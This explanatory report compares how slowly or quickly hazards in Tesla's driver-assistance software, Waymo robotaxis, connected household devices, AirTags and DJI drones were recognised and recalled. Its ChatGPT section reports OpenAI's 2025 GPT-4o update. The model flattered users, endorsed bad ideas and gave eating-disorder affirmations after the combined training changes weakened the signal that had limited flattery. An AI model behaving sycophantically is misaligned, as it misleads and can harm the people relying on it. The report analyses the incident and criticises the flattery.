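| September 2026 | Cybercab enters service without a steering wheel or pedals | No driver |

For more than five years, most of these cars could check a driver's attention only by measuring the force on the steering wheel. A driver could pass that check with a light tug while looking at a phone. Meanwhile, the cars took over more of the driving. The experiments on complacency suggest that it is bad to give drivers less to do while checking their attention so poorly.

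### From the first death to the recall

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, looked for a defect and closed the case in January 2017 without finding one. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, was more critical. In September 2017, it concluded that force on the steering wheel was a poor measure of whether a driver was paying attention.

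NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again on 13 August 2021 because Teslas using it had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to the agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot had allegedly been on.

NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. In 145, the car slid off a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering.

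These accidental switch-offs are an interaction hazard. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the car stopped steering itself but the cruise control kept it moving. If the driver didn't notice the change, nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in most detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

NHTSA linked 14 deaths to driver inattention, all from 13 crashes in the group of 211. The 956 crashes included 16 other fatal ones, and NHTSA had too little information to decide whether inattention played a role in four of them, so the true number of deaths may be higher.

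NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the best evidence about what the drivers were doing. Investigators could work out how long the obstacle was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres in five seconds, which is normally enough for an alert driver to stop on a dry road. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

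These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for paying attention. NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with software that took over much of the driving. Other systems let a driver nudge the wheel and then resumed steering, but Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust.

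One of the crashes it described happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Tesla travelling at highway speed hit the side of a truck turning across its path, much as Joshua Brown's car had done seven years earlier.

NHTSA could not say how often cars on Autopilot crashed. Tesla's automatic reports come largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. The agency therefore based its finding on how the crashes happened, which is reasonable evidence of a design fault but cannot show whether Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented.

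### Did the recall work?

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's remedy was another remote update, which made the warnings larger on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended repeat offenders from Autopilot for a week.

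Remote updates can repair many cars quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, had received the remedy by January 2026. Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely come close to that percentage.

But a car can receive a remedy that does not work. NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another one into the recall the same day. It had already found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the new software, none with a reported injury. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. This part made the cruise control stop along with the steering and was meant to prevent accidental switch-offs. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) that the agency's testers could turn this option off while driving.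 With the cabin camera covered, the testers also found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

The 20 crashes amount to fewer than five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the last year of the main investigation. But the count was preliminary and some cars had only just received the update, so these figures alone don't prove that the recall succeeded or failed.

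In August 2025, a jury considered Autopilot's design in a case about an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla had driven through a junction and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked vehicle. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The jury put one third of the blame on Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver and said it would appeal. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, adds that Tesla had claimed not to have a crash report that the car had sent it.

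### Full Self-Driving without radar

In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its new cars and relying on cameras alone. It also sent out software that was supposed to detect when the cameras' view was impaired and warn the driver. NHTSA has been examining that software since October 2024. Its report *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

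The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an improvement the next day. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told the agency that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage in March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* puts the number of vehicles at 3,203,754 and says this stage typically comes before a recall. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asked what Tesla's engineers meant by "regressions", a common software term for cases where a new version does something worse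 than an old one. It requested comparisons between versions going back to the 2021 change, a kind of check that a moving baseline leaves out.

The title of that document suggests, but doesn't prove, that radar would have prevented the nine crashes. NHTSA found the earlier pattern of Autopilot crashes in every version of Tesla's hardware, including those with radar.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD switched on. It had 58 reports at the time, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes cars that entered junctions on a red light, sometimes after stopping for it, and cars that moved into oncoming lanes. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. *Tesla granted more time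 in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the agency was looking at 62 complaints by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that they must be ready to intervene.

Not every new ability has proved dangerous. NHTSA also investigated a feature that lets owners move an empty car around a car park by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency knew of about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed the case in April 2026. The cars were moving slowly, so they were unlikely to hurt anyone.

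The more serious crashes have continued. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed this, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in federal records. Tesla had redacted much of the detail, so outsiders cannot tell what part the software played.

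Tesla has moved on to driverless cars, so it cannot blame a driver when something goes wrong. The Cybercab began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining how far Tesla's declaration that the car meets federal standards depends on treating some of those standards as inapplicable.

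### How safe is Full Self-Driving?

Tesla argues that FSD prevents far more crashes than it causes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports the company's February 2026 figures of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, or one every 5.3 million miles. Tesla estimates that the average US vehicle has one every 660,000 miles, which would make FSD about eight times safer.

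That comparison has several faults, and most of them favour Tesla. It counts crashes in Teslas mainly when an airbag or similar device goes off, but counts crashes in the wider population when a vehicle is towed, which happens after many milder accidents. The average American car is also over 12 years old and lacks safety features that come with any new car. Two US senators made these objections in a letter to NHTSA published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). They also pointed out that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the last five seconds, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30. If FSD does something alarming and the driver takes over but crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's statistics leave the crash out. They also leave out crashes that destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

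Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters' *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* called the statistics misleading marketing.

Tesla replies that it chose the federal data that best matched its own, and that the most direct comparison is between Teslas on FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves. This is a fair point, but FSD's advantage is much smaller in that comparison. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used Tesla's November 2025 highway figures to compare FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have modern safety features, and found that FSD was 1.8 times better.

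Tesla has since published a breakdown by type of road, as part of its case for approval in Europe. EVwire reports that on FSD, major collisions in North America in 2025 were 44.7% lower on highways, 68.8% lower on main roads, 49.6% lower on urban roads and 40.3% lower on local streets, apparently compared with Teslas driven by hand. That makes FSD 1.7 to 3.2 times better, depending on the road. If the figures are right, reductions of that size would still save many lives.

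They may not be right, because drivers choose when to use FSD. If someone switches it off in fog or heavy traffic, the hardest miles are counted as human driving. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD is more dangerous than human drivers, and that nobody can tell from what Tesla has published.

Tesla's *Article 39* page also reports 793,000 test miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with as many as one collision every 264,000 miles, a worse rate than Tesla's figure for the average American vehicle. The much larger North American data are more informative, despite their faults.

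An average over billions of miles is also a poor measure of any single upgrade. In *Former Tesla employees say full self-driving is nowhere near as capable*, Jacobs reports former employees' accounts that drivers had to intervene more often after some software updates and less often after others. InsideEVs (2025) noted that Tesla's published figure for Autopilot had worsened for three quarters in a row, to one crash every 6.36 million miles. A claim that the system is eight times safer than the average car would not show either trend.

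### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, took almost the opposite approach. It owns its taxis, runs them without drivers, and decides where they may go. It opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, then added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Passengers could not ride on freeways until November 2025. By February 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas and planned to enter 20 more cities that year, according to Fortune (2026).

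Waymo's published safety record is very good. The company claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. Its cars also have no driver who can switch the system off when the road gets difficult. Koopman, who dismissed Tesla's statistics, calls Waymo's benchmark much more nuanced. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that two independent analyses supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

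Waymo's figures are still open to doubt because the company chose the benchmark and its cars are newer than most of those in the comparison. David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Fortune quotes, argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. The figures also cover too few miles to show much about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles, so they would average only one or two in 127 million.

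Waymo's expansion is fairly strong evidence that releasing a product in stages can work. While the service was small, an undiscovered fault could affect only a few hundred cars on streets the company knew well, and Waymo entered each new city after its cars had driven millions of miles in the previous ones. It is not proof, because Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in other ways too. They have radar and laser sensors as well as cameras, and they do not depend on a passenger to pay attention.

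### The school buses

Expanding city by city did not protect Waymo from a bad software update, because an update can go to every city at once. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version that sometimes let its cars drive past stopped school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. All 50 states require drivers to stop, since children may be crossing.

The cause was another interaction hazard, between two rules that would each have been sensible on their own. Waymo's cars were supposed to stop for school buses and to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's recall documents, excerpted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the software could classify a car that was waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

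Outsiders noticed the problem first. An Atlanta television station showed a video in September, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that by 5 December school districts had counted 20 incidents in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a student was still in the road. Nobody was hurt, so none of the incidents would have appeared in Waymo's comparison of injury crashes.

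Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so 26 incidents in 15 weeks is roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. To be 95% sure of seeing one in ordinary test driving, the company would have needed about 3.5 million miles, which its taxis cover in less than two weeks. It could instead have parked a bus on a test track, or simulated one, and repeated the situation with every new version.

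Waymo said it had repaired all the affected cars by 17 November, and it filed a recall on 10 December. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the recall, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

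Similarly, AECL redesigned a switch on the Therac-25 and announced a huge improvement while the real fault remained. Waymo had at least found a real cause, and the school buses' cameras made the later failures hard to overlook.

### ChatGPT learns to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the AI model that most people used in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

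OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. The developer Simon Willison found it thin, but he was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good engineering report on a system failure (Willison, 2025).

That later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how small improvements added up to a hazard. OpenAI typically tests many minor changes separately, then combines them into one new model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. User ratings, for example, are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with an answer.

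During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that its main signal had been limiting flattery, and that the combined changes weakened that signal's influence. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores two points less than a frank one on the main signal, but three points more on user ratings. If ratings count for 30% of the total score, the frank answer scores half a point higher overall, but if they count for 50%, the flattering answer does. Somewhere between those weights, the training starts to favour flattery, although nobody has added a rule in favour of it.

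OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the change. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Their approval should have reassured OpenAI less than it did, since people often enjoy flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of its tests before release measured it.

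The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the good numbers or a few uneasy experts. It trusted the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account mentions competitors, so the case provides no direct evidence that OpenAI was racing anyone.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

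OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

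### Why one hazard took days and another took years

| Hazard | First sign | Recall or withdrawal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27–29 April 2025 | 3 to 5 days |
| Waymo and school buses | September 2025 | December 2025 | About 3 months |
| FSD in poor visibility | November 2023 | None by July 2026 | Over 2½ years |
| Inattention on Autopilot | May 2016 | December 2023 | 7 years 7 months |

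The length of the longest lag depends partly on when the count starts. Tesla's recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation in 2021.

People noticed ChatGPT's flattery sooner partly because more of them could see it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and any of them could see the flattery by asking it a question. The Autopilot crashes that NHTSA linked to inattention were scattered over more than five years, and most drivers never had one. ChatGPT's users could also compare the new version with the previous day's, while Autopilot's checks had been weak from the start, so owners had no safer version to compare it with.

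Autopilot's failures were also easier to blame on the user. When a chatbot praises a terrible idea, there is no one else obvious to blame. But every Autopilot crash involved a driver who had agreed to watch the road and hadn't, so each one looked like ordinary bad driving until someone compared hundreds of them. Tesla also had more to lose by admitting a defect. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, while Tesla faced lawsuits and had built much of its reputation on driving software.

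The National Transportation Safety Board had noticed the danger of Autopilot and described it publicly in 2017, 16 months after Joshua Brown's death. Most of the delay came after that, while Tesla kept adding abilities to Autopilot and NHTSA had not yet decided that the design was defective. More data might have shortened the argument, but somebody with the power to order a recall also had to accept that a foreseeable human failing can be a fault in the car.

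The three days for ChatGPT also make OpenAI look a little better than it should, because they measure how quickly people noticed a sudden jump. GPT-4o had already been through several updates since its launch in May 2024. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy during that time, so the version it restored had never passed one either. If each of five updates had made the model 10% more flattering, the total increase would have been 61%, but it might not have become obvious on any one weekend.

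## How did connected household devices come to endanger people who do not own them?

Naibel Benavides Leon was standing beside a road in Key Largo when someone else's Tesla killed her. Some household devices have harmed people much further away. Hijacked cameras in Brazil and Vietnam helped cut Americans off from popular websites, and stalkers have used small tags made for finding lost keys to follow their victims. The risks came from added features that buyers wanted, such as a network link, a way to find lost property or a longer flight. Makers could easily overlook these dangers because they mostly checked whether a product might hurt the household that used it.

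### Mirai

An internet-connected security camera can send data to anyone, not only to its owner. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, somebody takes control of many devices, together called a botnet, and makes them all send traffic to one target until it can no longer serve its real users.

Mirai, malicious software that appeared in August 2016, built botnets mainly out of cameras, video recorders and home routers. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it for seven months. It infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak. Infecting them took little skill, because many makers had shipped their products with weak default passwords.

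On 21 September 2016, Mirai hit the website of the cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of data a second, 35 times as much as the average attack on his site. A month later, attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal or Twitter for much of the day. Antonakakis and colleagues matched about 71% of the addresses in that attack to Mirai, so other devices may also have taken part. Bursztein argues in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that the attackers were fighting over computer games and that the famous websites were not the intended targets.

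Each device sent little traffic. The hosting company OVH reported an attack of about one terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second from 145,000 devices, or about 7 megabits a second from each, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. Bursztein notes that OVH's total was well above anything his own team measured, so the true figure may be lower. An engineer testing a single camera would have found nothing that could trouble a large company.

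In November 2016, a man trying to secretly take control of routers used by customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German internet provider, accidentally disrupted about 900,000 of them with a faulty version of the Mirai malware. The weakness was in the system for managing the routers remotely. Remote updates also let the company repair them quickly, but the owners of most hijacked cameras had no such help.

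### Why makers had no reason to pay for security

Schneier (2016), a security expert, told Congress in *Testimony at the U.S. House of Representatives Joint Hearing*, a few weeks after the Dyn attack, that the market would not solve this problem. A hijacked camera still worked, so its owner had no reason to complain, and its maker was already selling newer models. The damage fell on other people, so Schneier called it "a form of invisible pollution".

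Suppose proper security would add $2 to the price of a camera and prevent $5 of damage to strangers. Society would be $3 better off for each camera sold. But a shopper comparing two boxes sees only that one camera costs $2 more, so a maker that adds the security loses sales to one that doesn't.

Schneier wanted governments to set minimum standards or let companies such as Dyn sue the makers. He expected rules in a few large markets to improve products everywhere, since a maker has little reason to write two versions of its software. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the decisions of a handful of manufacturers strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. *Superspreaders* (2021) reached a similar conclusion and suggested that governments could achieve a lot by acting together against a small number of makers. It also found that, five years after the attacks, many makers still lacked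 an incentive to secure their products.

### What did ten years of warning change?

The attacks became much larger. In November 2025 the Aisuru/Kimwolf botnet sent 31.4 terabits a second at a target for 35 seconds, according to The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026). That was about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs's website and, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026), nearly six times the size of the largest attack of 2024.

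The devices had not become much safer. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the Kimwolf botnet had infected more than two million of them, about two-thirds of which were television boxes with no security built in. A second report by Krebs on Security (2026) describes another botnet, Badbox 2.0, which runs on malicious software already installed on many such boxes when their makers or sellers ship them.

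Telling the owners doesn't always help. On a mailing list run by NANOG (2026), an association of network operators, an employee of a small internet provider described customers who called about slow connections. When staff explained that a television box was using up the whole line, some customers replied that they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or accused the company of trying to sell them cable television. This is one person's account, but it suggests that owners notice slightly more than Schneier expected and respond about as he predicted.

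On 19 March 2026, police in the US, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. The botnets had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some victims had lost tens of thousands of dollars.

It is hard to tell how much this operation achieved. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites, blocked 130 attacks of more than one terabit a second in the first quarter of the year, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) describes the police action as the likely reason for the fall, and Cloudflare calls it a possible one. But the number first rose sixfold immediately after the raids. Some of these attacks may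 also have come from equipment other than household devices. Meanwhile, Cloudflare's count of network-level attacks of all sizes rose from 13.2 million to 18.2 million.

Mirai has stayed in use after its creators lost interest in it, because one of them published the code in 2016 and others have adapted it ever since. In August 2026, ten years after Mirai first appeared, Cloudflare (2026) blocked about 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai, which was about a fifth of everything the company blocked at the network level that quarter.

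Defences have improved more than the devices have. Cloudflare blocked the record attack automatically, and its network can now carry about 16 times as much traffic. A small business without such protection is still exposed, since 100 megabits a second can overwhelm an ordinary server. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) describes very large attacks that overwhelmed internet providers' own equipment, which can also disconnect customers and networks that nobody was targeting.

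The warnings mostly led potential victims to spend money, and some governments have only recently tried to make manufacturers do so. Britain banned easily guessed default passwords on new consumer devices in April 2024, and most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act begin in December 2027, but neither law makes a television box bought in 2022 any safer.

### Devices that outlive their support

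A product can also become more dangerous because its maker stops updating its software. Security researchers keep finding flaws in old software, so a device without updates gets easier to hijack each year.

Household appliances are particularly exposed because they last so long. In *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices*, Buchmann (2026) examined three smart refrigerators, from Bosch, Samsung and LG, that should physically last more than ten years. He listed eight uses, from cooling to ordering food, and traced every device, connection and company that each use relied on. He then asked what might stop each of these from working as it did on the day of purchase, leaving out problems that ordinary refrigerators share.

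Some refrigerators have few buttons and leave the settings to a phone app, which needs the maker's servers. If the maker closes the servers, starts charging for them or violates new privacy rules, the owner may lose control of the temperature. Buchmann found no risk he would class as threatening, such as severe food poisoning, because he assumed that people in a home would notice spoiled food. The risk might be greater in a hospital that kept medicines in such a refrigerator.

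That reassurance applies only to the owner, because Buchmann did not rate harm to outsiders. An unsupported refrigerator that still cools well could join a botnet. *Safety, Security, and Privacy Threats Posed by Accelerating Trends* (Fu, Kohno and colleagues, 2020) calls such abandoned devices "zombies" and notes that start-ups often go bankrupt or lose interest soon after launching a product.

If a maker sells a million refrigerators a year, and each lasts 15 years but gets updates for only five, eventually ten million of the 15 million in use will have no support. This would be true even if the maker released a safer model every year.

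Hackers working for the Chinese state used hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices to disguise attacks on critical infrastructure. Most were old models that their makers no longer supported, and the owners probably noticed nothing. The FBI removed the malicious software from the routers in December 2023.

Fu and colleagues mention the drastic remedy of making manufacturers disable old devices remotely when support ends. That would protect strangers by destroying something the owner paid for. A better rule might require manufacturers to cut the internet connection but keep the appliance working. They would have to plan for this from the start, for example by fitting a refrigerator with a temperature dial.

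### Could household appliances black out a city?

Attackers can use a hijacked camera only to send data, but they could also use a hijacked heater to draw a lot of electricity. Power stations must match demand from second to second. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and some may disconnect to avoid damage, leaving the rest to supply more. Power lines can also overload and switch off, which shifts their current to other lines.

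Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated what would happen if an attacker controlled many high-wattage appliances at once. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer 2008 peak, a 1% rise in demand set off a chain of failures that disconnected 263 lines and left 86% of demand unmet. Causing that rise would take about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households. They also found that a 5% rise at peak times could raise the cost of generating power by 20%, so an attack might be profitable without causing a blackout.

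Huang, Cárdenas and Baldick (2019) argued in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that real grids have several layers of automatic protection. They modelled a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points, including in detail how its protective equipment would react. Even under attacks stronger than those in the 2018 study, the grid usually avoided a complete blackout. In some simulations it split into separate parts or cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest.

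A deliberate power cut can leave a family without heating just as a grid collapse can, but it is much less serious for everyone else, because operators can reconnect a few districts far more easily than they can restart a whole grid. The 2019 study is more convincing about the grid it examined, since it left less out. It doesn't prove that every country's grid is as well protected, and a further study co-written by Cárdenas in 2022 found that a better-informed attacker could do more damage than the earlier work had suggested.

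The number of hijacked devices is a poor guide to this danger, because some devices use far more power than others. Kimwolf had almost ten times as many devices as the simulated attack on Poland needed, but a television box uses only about five watts, so two million of them draw 10 megawatts. By comparison, 210,000 air conditioners at one kilowatt each draw 210 megawatts. The risk will therefore depend more on how makers secure connected heaters, air conditioners and car chargers than on the total number of smart devices.

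### The key finder that could follow a person

People can misuse a location tracker without hijacking it. Apple's AirTag, which went on sale in April 2021 for $29, is a disc about the size of a large coin that people attach to keys or luggage. Because it cannot work out its own position, it sends out a short-range radio signal, and any iPhone that passes nearby reports the location to the tag's owner.

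In 2019, Apple began using its customers' devices to find lost phones and laptops. Other companies had been selling key finders for years, but their networks were much smaller than Apple's, which included almost a billion devices. The small tag and the large network were each useful and fairly harmless, but together they could locate a person almost anywhere in a city, and that person might not know the tag was there.

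Apple saw this hazard before the launch. An iPhone warned its user if someone else's AirTag seemed to be travelling with them, and a tag made a noise after three days away from its owner. But Android phones showed no warning, so their users could be followed for three days before hearing anything. Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* had a colleague track him and reported in early May that the protections were inadequate.

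In June 2021 Apple shortened the time before an AirTag separated from its owner makes a noise to between eight and 24 hours. In December it released an app that let Android users search for nearby AirTags. They had to start the search themselves, so the app mainly helped people who already suspected they were being tracked.

The news site Motherboard published the first substantial count in April 2022. Eight American police departments had given it eight months of reports that mentioned AirTags, 150 in all. In 50 of them, a woman contacted the police because her phone warned her about a tag she didn't own, and half of these women named a man they suspected, such as a former partner.

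These reports do not show that AirTags increased stalking. Cheap satellite trackers had been on sale for years, and most gave the victim no warning, so some of the women may have discovered a kind of surveillance that used to go unnoticed. But the count also leaves out anyone whose phone could not warn them. Police reports alone are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

In May 2023 Apple and Google published a draft standard that would let any phone detect any maker's tracker, and rivals including Samsung and Tile expressed support. Apple and Google introduced warnings based on the standard on iPhones and Android phones in May 2024, just over three years after the AirTag went on sale. Apple had recognised the danger from the beginning, but for most of those three years it protected its own customers much better than other people.

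The standard also makes trackers less useful for catching thieves, because a thief with a phone gets the same warning as a stalker's victim. Tile tried to make theft protection a selling point in February 2023 with an anti-theft mode that hid its tags from its own scanning feature. Customers who wanted it had to prove their identity and agree to a $1 million penalty if they used a tag for stalking. These conditions might deter a careful criminal, but someone obsessed with a former partner may not be thinking about penalties.

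### Camera drones that became weapons

DJI, which later made the Romo robot vacuum, released its first Phantom in January 2013. The small four-rotor drone held its position by satellite navigation, so a beginner could take steady pictures from the air. Later models sent back a live view, avoided obstacles and followed a moving subject. DJI meant these features for wedding photographers and surfers, but soldiers can also use an aircraft that hovers steadily and shows them what is behind a hill.

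DJI's advertised flight times grew in modest steps, from 28 minutes for the Phantom 4 in 2016 to 31 for the Mavic 2 in 2018, 34 for the Mavic Air 2 in 2020 and 46 for the Mavic 3 in 2021. If the radio link allows it, the distance a drone can cover grows in proportion to its flight time, and the area it can reach grows with the square of that time. Going from 28 to 46 minutes therefore makes the area about 2.7 times as large. Photographers would have welcomed each increase, and a reviewer who considered only the danger to the photographer would have had little reason to object.

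Early incidents were mostly embarrassing. In January 2015 a man accidentally crashed a DJI Phantom drone in the grounds of the White House, and within days DJI announced a software update to stop its drones from flying over central Washington. By early 2017 the danger was obvious, because Islamic State was attacking Iraqi soldiers in Mosul with small drones of the kind sold in shops. In May 2017, about four years after the first Phantom was released, the head of US Special Operations Command said commercial drones had been his forces' most daunting problem of the previous year.

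DJI responded by blocking flights over much of Iraq and Syria. Later in 2017 it introduced AeroScope, a system that let police and airports identify its drones and find their pilots. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukrainian officials accused Russian forces of using AeroScope to locate Ukrainian drone pilots. DJI denied helping either side, and that April it suspended business in both countries.

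DJI's restrictions did not keep its drones off the battlefield, since both armies could buy them through other countries. China, where DJI is based, restricted exports of some drones and parts from September 2023. By then many workshops were building attack drones from hobby components, so one company's restrictions mattered less. In January 2025 short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other type of weapon, according to United Nations monitors. Many of these had never been camera drones, so the figure covers much more than the harm done by DJI's products.

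Since March 2024 the US has enforced a rule that makes most drones easier to trace by requiring them to broadcast their identity and their pilot's location. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of its automatic no-fly zones in the US with warnings that a pilot can dismiss, arguing that enforcing the rules was the authorities' job. The change helps firefighters and others with permission to fly in restricted areas, who used to wait for DJI to unlock their drones. It also removes an obstacle for careless pilots, such as the man who crashed a drone at the White House.

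## Are home robots and AI toys following the same path?

In December 2026, nearly all home robots are still simple, such as vacuum cleaners. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, people bought almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025. Only about 7,000 full-size humanoids (robots with a roughly human body, here over 140 centimetres tall) were sold that year, for commercial and professional work.

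Counts that include smaller humanoids are higher. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) repeats an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou thought only a few thousand were actually working and people had bought most of the others for entertainment.

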